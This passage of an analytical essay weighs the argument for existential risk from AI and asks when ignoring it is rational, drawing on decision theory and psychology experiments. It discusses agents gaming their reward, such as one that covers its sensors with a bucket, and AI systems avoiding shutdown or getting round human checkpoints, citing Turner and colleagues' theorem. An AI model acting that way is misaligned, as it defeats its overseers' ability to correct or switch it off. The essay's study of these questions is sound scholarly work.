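Ng also gives reasons people might spread fear of AI. He says individuals gain attention and speaking fees, nonprofits raise money to fight imaginary dangers, and large companies may want regulation that keeps out smaller competitors. He grants that some worried people are sincere.

Treating such a list as a refutation would be a genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim false because of where it came from. In the 1940s, the writer C. S. Lewis named one version of this "Bulverism", the practice of assuming that opponents are wrong and explaining how they came to be so silly. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only says that because he is a man. Lewis also gave the example of a man who says he has a large bank balance.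 To find out whether this is wishful thinking, someone has to add up the figures, not study the man's psychology. It makes sense to ask why he got the total wrong only after checking that it is wrong.

Attributing dismissal of AI risk to a lack of incentive can also be Bulverism. PauseAI's list of psychological obstacles comes close. Someone could explain Ng's position the same way, because he has built businesses around AI and AI education and would presumably lose business if fear kept students away. But his business interests don't affect his three probabilities, which readers can check for themselves.

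A person's motives matter when an onlooker has to take their word. Kelly lists freedom from bias among the reasons to defer to someone's judgement, and admits that he might judge his own work less objectively than someone else would. Suppose an executive whose company sells AI has studied the argument. Because accepting it would be expensive, she would reject it 90% of the time if it fails and 70% of the time if it holds. Her rejection raises the onlooker's credence that the argument fails from 50% to only 56%, compared with 70% for the disinterested colleague's rejection. If she accepts the argument against her own interest, that credence drops from 50% to 25%, a larger drop than the colleague's acceptance would cause.

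By the same reasoning, a sceptic's word counts for more if he has something to lose by being sceptical. In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a podcast interview recorded in October 2025, Thorstad said he thought existential risk was much lower than people believe. He also disclosed that his postdoctoral job was funded mainly by effective altruists, whose movement has put a lot of money into AI safety. He has since taken many similar grants. This is a reason to take his testimony a little more seriously, although a funder may also value a good critic.

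### Objections to particular premises

Readers can assess Thorstad's published arguments without trusting him. Power can be useful to an agent that never seeks enough of it to disempower humanity, so Thorstad examines two defences of the claim that AI systems would seek that much.

One common defence starts from misalignment. Thorstad points out that an AI could be misaligned but harmless if, for example, it valued people drinking green tea slightly too much. A dangerous one would have to care far too little about whether it disempowered people, or so much about something else that it disempowered them anyway. He accepts that training can go wrong. One agent, rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. But he thinks these examples rely on very simple systems, and that language models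 understand what people mean. When he told GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up research.

This is the weakest part of Thorstad's case. The model's answer shows that it could identify what people would find acceptable, but the argument is about what a system will do, and a system can identify a rule without being motivated to follow it. Thorstad himself notes that an AI that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly serve its goals by telling anyone.

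He is more persuasive about a mathematical defence that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Suppose an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Each room lets it move between several states, while shutting down leaves it in one state for ever. If we assign a reward to every state and then shuffle the rewards in every possible way, entering a room will be better than shutting down in more of the arrangements, because the rooms contain more states where a high reward could land. In this sense, "most" goals give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

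Thorstad has three replies:

- Avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.
- Replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same counting, most goals now favour Dreamland, so there is an easy way to make the agent harmless. If a clever agent would see that all this sheep-counting is much like being switched off, then counting states doesn't show that it would resist being switched off either.
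- Counting possible goals doesn't show which goals an agent is likely to have. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, but a longer list of possible crimes doesn't make him more likely to want to commit one.

The third reply is central to the disagreement. Thorstad's upbringing made him unlikely to want to rob anyone, and he thinks even imperfect training could do something similar for an AI. Someone who doubts this can accept everything he says about the theorem and still worry, because the argument's second premise is that giving AI systems the right goals will be hard. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney takes a position between the two sides, finding at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But Tarsney thinks this claim may not help much in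 predicting what agents will do.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues against a different idea, that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they are vastly more intelligent than people. In one model he criticises, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. He compares this to a 1960 model of population growth that predicted an infinite population by 2026. Good ideas also tend to get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of computer chip research fell by a factor of 18, and chips kept improving only because companies and governments put far more people and money into the research. This is a serious objection to forecasts of an intelligence explosion, but such an explosion is not one of Carlsmith's six premises, so a person could agree with all of Thorstad's objection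 and still accept the AI risk argument.

The argument needs all of its premises, so critics can reject it for different reasons. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They disagree with many forecasters about what happens next, because they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. For example, AI might discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless people reformed them. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

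Kapoor and colleagues mainly doubt the fourth premise, that power-seeking by AI will go so far that humanity permanently loses control. They don't dismiss the danger. They want many kinds of defence besides aligning AI, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to treating AI as if it were a separate species. The main difficulty for their position is that a regulator can delay a company that wants to sell a drug, but may not be able to delay an AI system that ignores the rules. People who have studied the argument can reasonably disagree about whether institutions would slow such a system down.

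### The popular case against the risk

Much of the public criticism looks very different. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found "hardly any" scholarly publications that set out the sceptical position rigorously. They took three arguments from the media, wrote out the premises and found all three wanting:

- The distraction argument holds that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. Swoboda and colleagues reply that politicians and companies have continued to deal with current harms, and that attention to one problem need not come at the expense of another.
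- The argument from human frailty holds that AI is dangerous only in combination with human carelessness or malice, so people should work on those instead of on scenarios of AI takeover. The reply is that working out which human failings matter most may require studying those scenarios.
- The checkpoints argument holds that people will have several chances to intervene, for example by not building a dangerous system, not giving it access to weapons or turning it off. The reply is that a superintelligent system could get round the later checkpoints, while competition and disagreement about the danger could make people miss the earlier ones.

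The first two arguments are mostly about what people should pay attention to. Someone could accept that talk of extinction distracts from biased software and still think extinction is likely. Only the checkpoints argument directly challenges a premise of the AI risk argument, so a person who dismisses the risk as a distraction has not yet disagreed with any of Carlsmith's premises.

Swoboda and colleagues somewhat understate the scholarly opposition. They cite a post from Thorstad's blog but not his paper on the singularity hypothesis, which had appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in May 2024. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause on giant AI experiments. That is a reason to check whether they chose weak opponents, but it doesn't make their replies wrong. A more important weakness is in their reply on checkpoints, where they define a superintelligence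 as far better than people at almost everything, including planning and persuasion, and infer that it could acquire resources, hack its way to weapons and survive attempts to turn it off. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that capability turns into power over the world so easily, and defining superintelligence this way doesn't show that they're wrong.

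## When is it reasonable not to study the argument?

Nobody has time to study every alarming claim, so ignoring the AI risk argument could sometimes be sensible. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers a way to work out when. The easiest case is when learning takes no time or effort.

### Free information

In 1957, the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the history of the answer. In its best-known version, published in 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers a rational person's expected utility, which is the value of the possible outcomes weighted by how probable the person thinks they are.

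The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson made a closely related argument in 1931. In one of her examples, a photographer is deciding whether to visit a country town to take pictures that require fine weather. Suppose he would gain $100 if the weather is fine and lose $60 if it rains, and the two are equally likely. Going is worth $20 on average, so he goes if he has no more information. If he can first see a free and perfectly reliable forecast, he will go only when the weather will be fine, which is worth $50 on average. The forecast is therefore worth $30 to him. But if even a wet trip would earn him $10, he would go whatever the forecast, so the forecast would be worth nothing.

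Good's theorem generalises this. If E stands for the possible results of looking and A for the available actions, then

Σ P(E) × max EU(A | E) ≥ max Σ P(E) × EU(A | E)

The sums run over the results, and "max" picks the best action. On the left, the person looks first and chooses the best action for each result. On the right, she commits to one action for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because after looking she can still do whatever she would have done without looking. The two sides are equal when the same action is best whatever she finds.

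The theorem requires that looking cost nothing, that it not affect whether the actions succeed, and that the person revise her probabilities correctly. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the conclusion "clearly false" when stated without such conditions. According to the philosopher Gregory Wheeler, the traditional defence is that the apparent exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning. For example, if an insurer raises the premium of everyone who takes a medical test, the test isn't free even if the clinic charges nothing.

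### What study costs and who benefits

Reading takes time. The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Economic Theory of Political Action* (1957) that it is rational to acquire another piece of information only if the expected improvement in a decision is worth more than the time and other resources needed to get it. He applied this to voters. Suppose a woman would be $10,000 better off under one party than the other, and has a one in ten million chance of casting the deciding vote. Her expected benefit from voting for the party that is better for her is a tenth of a cent, which is less than a minute of her reading time is worth.

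Downs concluded that most citizens should learn no more about politics than they pick up anyway, through small talk or the car radio. This is called rational ignorance. Downs described becoming informed as "collectively rational, but individually irrational". Everyone might benefit if most voters were well informed, but no voter can bring that about alone, and each would share in the benefits even without doing the reading.

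The same reasoning applies to AI risk. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 2% chance that the danger is real. Ten hours of study would cost her $300 worth of time. She thinks there is a 10% chance that studying would raise her estimate to 11%, and a 90% chance that it would lower it to 1%. These figures average to the 2% she started with, as they must, because if she expected study to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already.

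She can also do something about the danger, such as paying for a small piece of research. This costs $4,000 and, if the danger is real, cuts the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion. If we value each of eight billion lives at $10 million and ignore future generations, the total at stake is $80,000 trillion. One trillionth of that is $80,000, which she multiplies by her credence:

| Her credence | Value of the action to everyone | Value minus the $4,000 cost |
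|---|---|---|
| 2%, before study | $1,600 | −$2,400 |
| 11%, after bad news | $8,800 | +$4,800 |
| 1%, after good news | $800 | −$3,200 |

If she doesn't study the argument, she should keep her money. Studying would change that decision only if she got bad news, and acting would then produce a net gain of $4,800. The chance of bad news is 10%, so studying is worth $480 to everyone together. It costs $300, so she should study if she counts everyone's gains as her own.

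If she counts only her own life, the action is worth a thousandth of a cent to her even if the danger is certain. She wouldn't pay $4,000 for that whatever she learned, so she would waste the $300 she spent on study. To justify the $4,000 on selfish grounds, even after bad news, the action would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 275.

If the action were a thousand times more effective, it would cut the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion. It would be worth $1.6 million to everyone combined at a credence of 2%, and $800,000 even at 1%. An altruist would pay the $4,000 whatever she might learn, so studying is again worth nothing to her and she acts without it. Studying is still worth nothing to the selfish person, who would gain at most a cent from the action.

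With these figures, study is worth its cost to the altruist only if the action cuts the chance of catastrophe by between roughly 0.8 and 4.6 in a trillion. Study is worth the most, $1,800, when the cut is 2.5 in a trillion, the point at which acting and not acting are equally good given a credence of 2%. People can therefore have good reason to skip the argument because they wouldn't act on it, or because they would act anyway. In this example, the selfish woman ignores the danger and the altruist pays to reduce it, both without studying the argument, and neither makes a mistake by her own standards.

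The altruist's case for not studying the argument depends on there being only one thing she can do. But she could support alignment research, campaign for a pause or, like Kapoor and colleagues, try to make society more resilient. Even if she is sure she should act, studying the premises could show her which of these would help most. The selfish person's case is stronger, because hardly any private citizen can change the risk enough to affect their own prospects.

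Downs lists four reasons why a rational person might still become well informed about politics: enjoying it, expecting a very close election, wanting to influence other people's votes, and wanting to influence policy as a lobbyist. The reasons that also apply to AI risk would attract people who find the subject fascinating and people who hope to persuade others, and neither group is likely to be typical of the public.

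### How a low credence can protect itself

The lower someone's credence, the less reason she has to check it. Suppose it is one in ten million, the probability of extinction in Ng's illustrative estimate. If her probabilities are coherent, she must think there is less than a one in a million chance that study would raise her credence to 11%. For the $4,000 action, study would then be worth less than half a cent even to an altruist. She doesn't study, so her credence doesn't change, and next year she has the same reason not to study.

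This is fine if she has good grounds for her estimate of one in ten million. If it was a first impression, she has no way of finding out that it was wrong. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes a trap of this kind called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. People who have a bad experience with something tend to avoid it, so they don't learn whether they were unlucky. People who have an unusually good experience try it again and discover that it was unusual. As a result, impressions that are too negative last longer than ones that are too positive.

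Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that this can happen even if people never avoid something completely. In his example, a learner draws two payoffs at random from a bell curve centred on zero, then draws ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The learner's final estimate is the average of all the draws. If the first two payoffs average +1, the ten new ones pull the expected estimate down to about 0.17. If they average −1, the single new one pulls it up only to about −0.67. Across many learners, the average estimate is too low by about a seventh of a standard deviation, and 59% of learners end up below the true value.

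The payoffs could stand for articles about AI risk, some better argued than others. If the few articles that put off the sceptics in *Motivation gaps* happened to be weaker than most, these readers will underestimate the argument and won't find out. Readers who began with unusually strong articles will keep reading, come across weaker ones and adjust. The bias is modest in Denrell's example, since 59% isn't far from half. It could also run the other way if worried readers continue only with authors who share their worry, because more reading then won't correct an overestimate.

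A more careful learner would allow for having seen very little. Denrell proves that ideal Bayesian learners, who do this perfectly, are not biased on average, but that in standard cases most of them still end up with estimates that are too low. A minority who end up well above the average offset the majority who end up slightly below it. So even if everyone were perfectly rational, most people could underestimate something because they stopped looking early.

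Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, tested a similar mechanism with trust. Participants watched short videos of people and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. *The Trust Gap*, an article about the experiment, reports that 120 participants each received €7.50. They underestimated how trustworthy the people in the videos were, even when they could earn money for accurate estimates. Participants who learned how everyone had behaved became less cynical than those who learned only about the people they had trusted.

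With AI risk, nobody can provide that kind of feedback. A year without a catastrophe is little evidence that a person was right to dismiss the danger, since few of the people who take it seriously expected one so soon. Other people can break the trap. According to *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, friends and bosses expose people to things they would otherwise have avoided. Someone who would never choose to read about AI risk may still have to attend a colleague's talk on it.

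Exposure may not be enough, however. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* describes an experiment in which the options changed in value over time. In the second period, people who saw only the results of their own choices picked the better option 44% of the time if the change had been an improvement and 67% if it had been a decline. Among a separate group who saw the results of both options, the gap was smaller, at 52% against 64%. Some people therefore failed to return to an option that they could see had improved. Someone who rejected the AI risk argument in 2012, when AI systems could do very little, may likewise have watched them improve without reconsidering the argument.

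### When a convincing argument is no evidence

Good's theorem assumes that people draw the right conclusions from what they learn. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander doubts this in his essay "Epistemic Learned Helplessness". He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric rewriting of ancient history and finding it obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right too, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in that field, so he should stop being moved by them and accept what most historians think.

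His reasoning is sound, because finding an argument convincing is no evidence for it if it would have seemed just as convincing when wrong. Studying the argument can even do harm. Suppose the woman in the example would end up with a credence of 11% however bad the argument was. She would then spend $4,000 on an action worth only $1,600 to everyone, given the 2% credence she had reason to hold. If she knows this about herself, she is better off skipping the ten hours of study.

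Alexander thinks that many people are right to protect themselves like this, since clever people can argue them into almost anything. His point applies to AI risk in particular because so much of the case consists of reasoning about systems that don't exist yet. A reader can follow Carlsmith's six premises, find each of them plausible, and still have no idea whether an expert would spot a hole in the third. (Alexander himself takes the danger from AI seriously.)

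The defence justifies falling back on an earlier opinion or on what experts think, but neither necessarily implies that the risk is low. Someone who can't judge arguments about AI can't judge the arguments against the danger either, so she has no more reason to be reassured by Ng than to be alarmed by Carlsmith. The defence is also weaker for a machine learning researcher who reads technical arguments for a living. She can hardly claim to be unable to assess an argument about how AI systems learn, although she may be unable to assess the parts about how governments would respond.

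### Knowing that the conclusion is false

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl goes further in his book *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). On his account, a person is open-minded towards an argument only if she is willing to become less confident of her own view after spending time on the argument, finding every step compelling and failing to find a flaw. He thinks that people should sometimes refuse to be open-minded in this sense. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, sets out the reasoning in three steps:

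1. A person can know that a controversial claim is true even when she faces an argument against it that she can't fault.
2. If she knows something, she should do whatever that fact is a decisive reason to do. If she knows that a glass contains petrol, for example, she shouldn't drink from it.
3. If an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to be swayed by it.

Suppose someone knows that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing John F. Kennedy, to use one of Fantl's examples. She then also knows that any argument to the contrary must be misleading, and may disregard it. She needn't study it unless doing so would serve some other purpose, such as persuading a friend.

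Fantl also thinks that amateurs can sometimes ignore arguments more easily than experts can. Gregory Stoutenburg's review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* explains this by comparison with a coin toss. It is no surprise when a fair coin lands heads twice in a row, so two heads are hardly evidence that a coin is biased. Likewise, it is no surprise when an amateur can't find the flaw in a statistical argument for psychic powers, so her failure is hardly evidence that they exist. A statistician's failure would be stronger evidence.

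Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, agrees with Fantl that people can sometimes dismiss arguments they can't fault, but disagrees about why. For Ballantyne, a reader can dismiss an article by industry-funded scientists who deny that smoking causes cancer because she knows that experts agree it does and that the writers may be biased. Fantl thinks it can be enough that a claim seems obvious to her. Ballantyne objects that an amateur's sense of what is obvious is unreliable on an esoteric subject, because she has seen too little of the evidence to develop good judgment. The amateur might also reflect that an expert in her position would have to think again, and that it would be strange if she could stay confident only because she hadn't done the work.

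Ballantyne's objection matters a great deal for AI risk. There is no expert consensus that the danger isn't real. Many people find it obvious that AI won't wipe out humanity, but they have no experience of machines more capable than people, so experience hasn't trained that intuition.

Fantl's principle also applies only to people who know that the conclusion is false, and he says it doesn't help them work out whether they do. The AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% can't claim to know that it's false. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a glass contains petrol should sniff it before drinking. Fantl fairly points out that when people are certain, it isn't enough to complain that they haven't engaged with the argument. A critic has to show that they don't know what they think they know. The same applies to people who are certain of doom and ignore Thorstad's arguments.

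### Failed prophecies

Someone who hasn't read the argument could point to a long record of failed predictions of disaster. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes this case in detail. In 1932, the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. From 1950, many people feared that "cobalt bombs" would make the whole planet radioactive, though nobody ever built one. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) popularised the idea that mass starvation would come in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned that industry would run out of resources and poison the world.

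In *The doomers were right*, algon33 says that LeCun has compared fears of AI to old fears about coffee. Alexander replies to such comparisons on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He says that one false alarm shows only that false alarms sometimes happen, which everybody already knew. Anyone making the comparison would have to show that false alarms are more common than dangers people ignored, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. He doubts that anyone has made such a count or could.

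Palladium's list has more than one item and deals with the end of civilisation, so it is better evidence than coffee. But it is weaker than it looks, because people may have prevented some of the disasters by acting on the warnings. Palladium says that most wealthy countries required industry to clean up in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It treats this as proof that industry can solve its problems, but someone had to worry about them first. Baldwin was also partly right, since bombers did destroy cities, though Europe recovered.

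The record of failed predictions also can't justify a very low probability that AI will end civilisation. If there have been 20 false predictions that technology would end civilisation, and we treat AI as the 21st with no other information, a standard formula called Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it comes true at 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. This calculation is crude, because some of the predictions were much sillier than others. But reaching one in a million by counting failures would take about a million of them. Anyone who wants to justify a probability that low has to say what is wrong with the argument about AI, and Palladium accepts that each prediction needs to be judged on its own reasoning.

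Any list of past false alarms is also subject to survivorship bias, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to list it. Suppose that each of 20 past dangers had a 10% chance of causing extinction. Humanity would have had only a 12% chance of surviving them all, but any survivors would look back on what seemed to be 20 false alarms.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen and survives. The prisoner couldn't have observed his own death, but he can still reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Similarly, humanity's survival is some evidence that the past dangers were small. If each had carried a risk of only 0.1%, humanity would have had a 98% chance of surviving all 20, about eight times the 12%.

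Survivorship is also a weaker objection to Palladium's list than to a list of predicted extinctions, because most of the predictions were about the collapse of civilisation, which would have left people alive to record it. People would also be left to record a permanent AI takeover that didn't kill everyone. Modern technology has caused no such collapse, which is some evidence for starting with a low credence, though not one so low that nothing in the argument could matter.

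### Tiny chances and huge stakes

Another reason for refusing to look is the suspicion that the argument is a trick. With enough at stake, any probability above zero can seem to require action. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun, so he asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will do so is one in 10 quadrillion. The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is then 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

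Most people think Pascal shouldn't have paid, although they disagree about why. If he did pay, anybody could take his money by naming a large enough number. In a sequel, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for the possibility that he has miscalculated his expected utilities. Pascal could also consider that keeping the wallet might have an equally improbable and equally enormous benefit.

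The probability of the danger in the example of the $4,000 action is 2%. The example can look like a mugging because it multiplies one in a trillion by $80,000 trillion, but the trillionth is how much difference one person's contribution makes. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares causes of this kind to voting. A voter has a tiny chance of deciding an election, but that doesn't make the election a trick or its result improbable. If ten billion people or organisations each cut the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion, the total reduction would be one percentage point.

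The worry about Pascal's mugging returns if the case depends on a minute probability of the danger itself, or on enormous numbers of future people. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger asks for a pint of beer on the grounds that everyday actions have an infinitesimal chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. Someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a quadrillion can reasonably dismiss appeals to trillions of future lives, but someone who puts it at 2% can't do so on these grounds, because people routinely take precautions against 2% risks. So whether the argument is a mugging depends on how probable the danger is, and calling it a mugging doesn't show that the probability is low.

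A different doubt about the one-in-a-trillion figure is that nobody can measure such a small effect, and the action might even make things worse, for example by speeding up AI development. If the woman thinks harm and benefit are about equally likely, the action has no expected value, however likely she thinks the danger is, and studying the case for the danger won't help her until she knows more about the remedies.

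### Relying on people who have looked

For most people, the best reason not to study the argument is that someone else can do it for them. If a thousand altruists each faced the $4,000 decision and trusted the same person to study the argument, her ten hours would still cost $300 but would be worth up to $480,000 to the group. If they all studied it separately, it would cost another $299,700 and might add very little. Societies rely on this division of labour for medicine, bridges and food safety, where hardly anyone checks the evidence personally.

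There is some evidence that following others can also protect people from the hot stove trap. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* reaches this conclusion by modelling trial-and-error learning. Someone learning alone is most likely to get stuck with a safe but inferior option if she gives a lot of weight to recent experience or sticks closely to whatever currently seems best. If some people in a group keep trying the better option, others can copy them.

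But deferring to others works only if someone keeps examining the argument. If everyone defers, they are only repeating one another's first impressions. Many AI researchers may have assumed, as Krueger once did, that their colleagues had good reasons not to worry. Only about one in ten of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed had taken a particular interest in the subject, so someone who defers to AI researchers in general is relying mostly on people who had not.

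She could defer only to people who have studied the argument, though they are harder to identify and some of them have incomes that depend on the answer. She might reasonably take a rough average of their views, which would probably give her a credence of a few percent or more. Deferring in this way wouldn't justify ridicule, and it could leave her close to the point where further study is most useful, because in the example the $4,000 action becomes worth its cost at a credence of exactly 5%.

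Deference also offers a quick way out of the trap for someone whose credence is one in ten million. By her reckoning, ten hours of reading would be a waste, but she can learn in a minute that the median AI researcher answered 5%. She might still think the researchers are wrong, but she would have to explain how she can be so sure of a figure 500,000 times lower than theirs. If she can't, she loses her reason for not reading the argument.

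### Power over the outcome

Studying the argument can be worth far more when the person has power. Suppose a minister could introduce a safety rule for AI companies that would cost the public $4 billion and, if the danger is real, cut the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. She has the same credence as the woman in the first example and expects the same results from study. The costs and benefits of acting are a million times larger, so ten hours of study are worth $480 million to everyone combined.

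If the danger is real, the rule is worth only $10 to the minister personally, for her own slightly better chance of survival. Self-interest gives her hardly more reason to study than it gives a private citizen, although her decision matters a million times more. Voters could reward her for getting it right, but they have little reason to find out whether she did. This is why it makes sense to speak of a duty to inquire. When someone decides on behalf of others, those others suffer the consequences of her ignorance, so she can't excuse it by saying that study wasn't worth her while.

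In the mathematician W. K. Clifford's classic example, from "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), a shipowner is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts that it is seaworthy, but talks himself out of his doubts by recalling how many voyages it has survived. The ship sinks. Clifford held that the owner was guilty of the passengers' deaths, however sincere his belief, because he had no right to believe the ship was safe on the evidence he had. Clifford also held that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. The owner's reasoning resembles the argument from failed prophecies, and it is inexcusable because he could have ordered an inspection and other people's lives depended on the ship.

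A passenger who boarded without inspecting the ship's hull did nothing wrong, because she couldn't judge its condition and could reasonably assume that the owner had checked. Similarly, a nurse or bus driver who has never read about AI risk has no duty to spend ten hours on it. The head of an AI company and an official who regulates one do have that duty. An engineer at the company is somewhere in between, depending on how much she could change.

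The duty doesn't depend on the danger being real. A minister who imposes the $4 billion rule out of alarm, without studying the argument and with a credence of 2%, spends $4 billion of public money on something worth $1.6 billion. She fails in the same way as a minister who dismisses the question, because both could have found out more before deciding for everyone else.

Influence over opinion is a kind of power too. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that when potentially harmful false beliefs are spreading, people have good reason to engage with at least some of those who hold them, to change their minds and add to what the community knows. A columnist who tells a million readers that AI risk is nonsense, or that doom is certain, has to study the argument herself, because most of those readers will reasonably not check.

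## How do incentives change what people look at and conclude?

A person who skips the AI risk argument because her time is better spent elsewhere could defend that choice. Incentives can also affect people in ways they would find harder to defend, first when they decide whether to look and then when they decide how much weight to give what they have seen. Researchers have studied both stages, mostly in experiments with small sums of money.

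### Finding reasons for a wanted conclusion

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argued that people try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. Their search for support is biased because they look through their memories for helpful facts, without realising that they would have recalled different ones if they had wanted the opposite conclusion.

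In experiments by Kunda and colleagues, students came to believe either that extraverts do better in life or that introverts do. Extraverts who thought introversion was an advantage rated themselves as less extraverted than they otherwise would have, but still much more extraverted than introverts rated themselves. Students who thought introversion was desirable were also quicker to remember times they had behaved like introverts. What students wanted to believe affected which memories came to mind, but what they already knew about themselves limited how far their self-ratings shifted.

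If Kunda is right, incentives should have little influence on what people conclude when the facts are plain, and more when the evidence can be read in several ways. Experts disagree widely about the AI risk argument, so incentives could have considerable influence on what people conclude about it. Readers who want reassurance and readers who want their fears confirmed can each find a distinguished scientist to agree with.

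### Learning which answer pays

If wanting a particular answer changes how people take in evidence, it should matter whether they learn which answer they want before or after seeing the evidence. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested this with a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Students read the testimony and then bargained in pairs, one for the injured motorcyclist and one for the driver, over how much of $100,000 the driver should pay. Delay cost them both money, and if they couldn't agree, they had to accept a judge's award. Among pairs who learned their sides before reading the testimony, 28% failed to agree, compared with 6% of pairs who learned them afterwards.

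Both groups had the same facts and the same stakes when they started bargaining, so the difference probably arose while they were reading. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude in their review, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. Giving people more to read may not reduce it. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* that bargainers who received more background information made more self-serving judgements of what was fair, presumably because they had more material to choose from.

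However, the original gap of 22 percentage points probably overstates the effect. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Students who knew their sides in advance again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. Hippel and Hoeppner call the replication a success, which overstates the result, because their own Bayesian analysis of the new data assigned most of the credibility to there being no effect. They attribute this to the effect being small, which would explain the data, but the difference might also be due to chance.

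Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020), in *Bribing the Self*, tested the idea in sales rather than lawsuits. Advisers judged two products and were told, either before or after judging them, that they would earn a commission on one. The commission distorted their advice more when they knew about it before judging. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, built on this design with more than 9,000 participants.

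In their game, an adviser recommends one of two products to a client who knows nothing about either. Each product is an urn of five balls, and the client receives the value of one ball drawn from the urn she picks. Product A has three $2 balls and two worth nothing. Product B is equally likely to have four $2 balls or two. The adviser sees one ball drawn from B and earns 15 cents for recommending whichever product carries the commission.

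The ball is useful but inconclusive evidence of whether B is the good version. If the ball is worth $2, the chance that B is good rises from a half to two-thirds, and B is worth $1.33 to the client on average, compared with $1.20 for A. If the ball is worth nothing, the chance falls to a quarter, and B is worth $1.00 on average. An adviser who takes the commission against the evidence costs the client an average of 13 cents by recommending A after a $2 ball, or 20 cents by recommending B after a worthless one.

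Saccardo and Serra-Garcia began by randomly assigning 299 advisers to see either the commission or the ball first. Among the 213 advisers for whom the ball and the commission favoured different products, 79% of those who saw the commission first recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62% of those who saw the ball first. When both favoured the same product, the order made no clear difference (89% and 86%). In a further test, advisers who saw both on the same screen behaved much like those who saw the commission first.

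Learning what would pay before judging the evidence, rather than after, changed the advice of about one adviser in six. Even among advisers who judged the evidence first, most recommended the product that paid them. Much of the bad advice therefore probably came from people who knew which product was better for the client and recommended the other one for the 15 cents. An onlooker who hears an executive call AI risk negligible is similarly unsure whether the executive has talked herself into that view or is just saying what is good for business.

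### Choosing to see the incentive first

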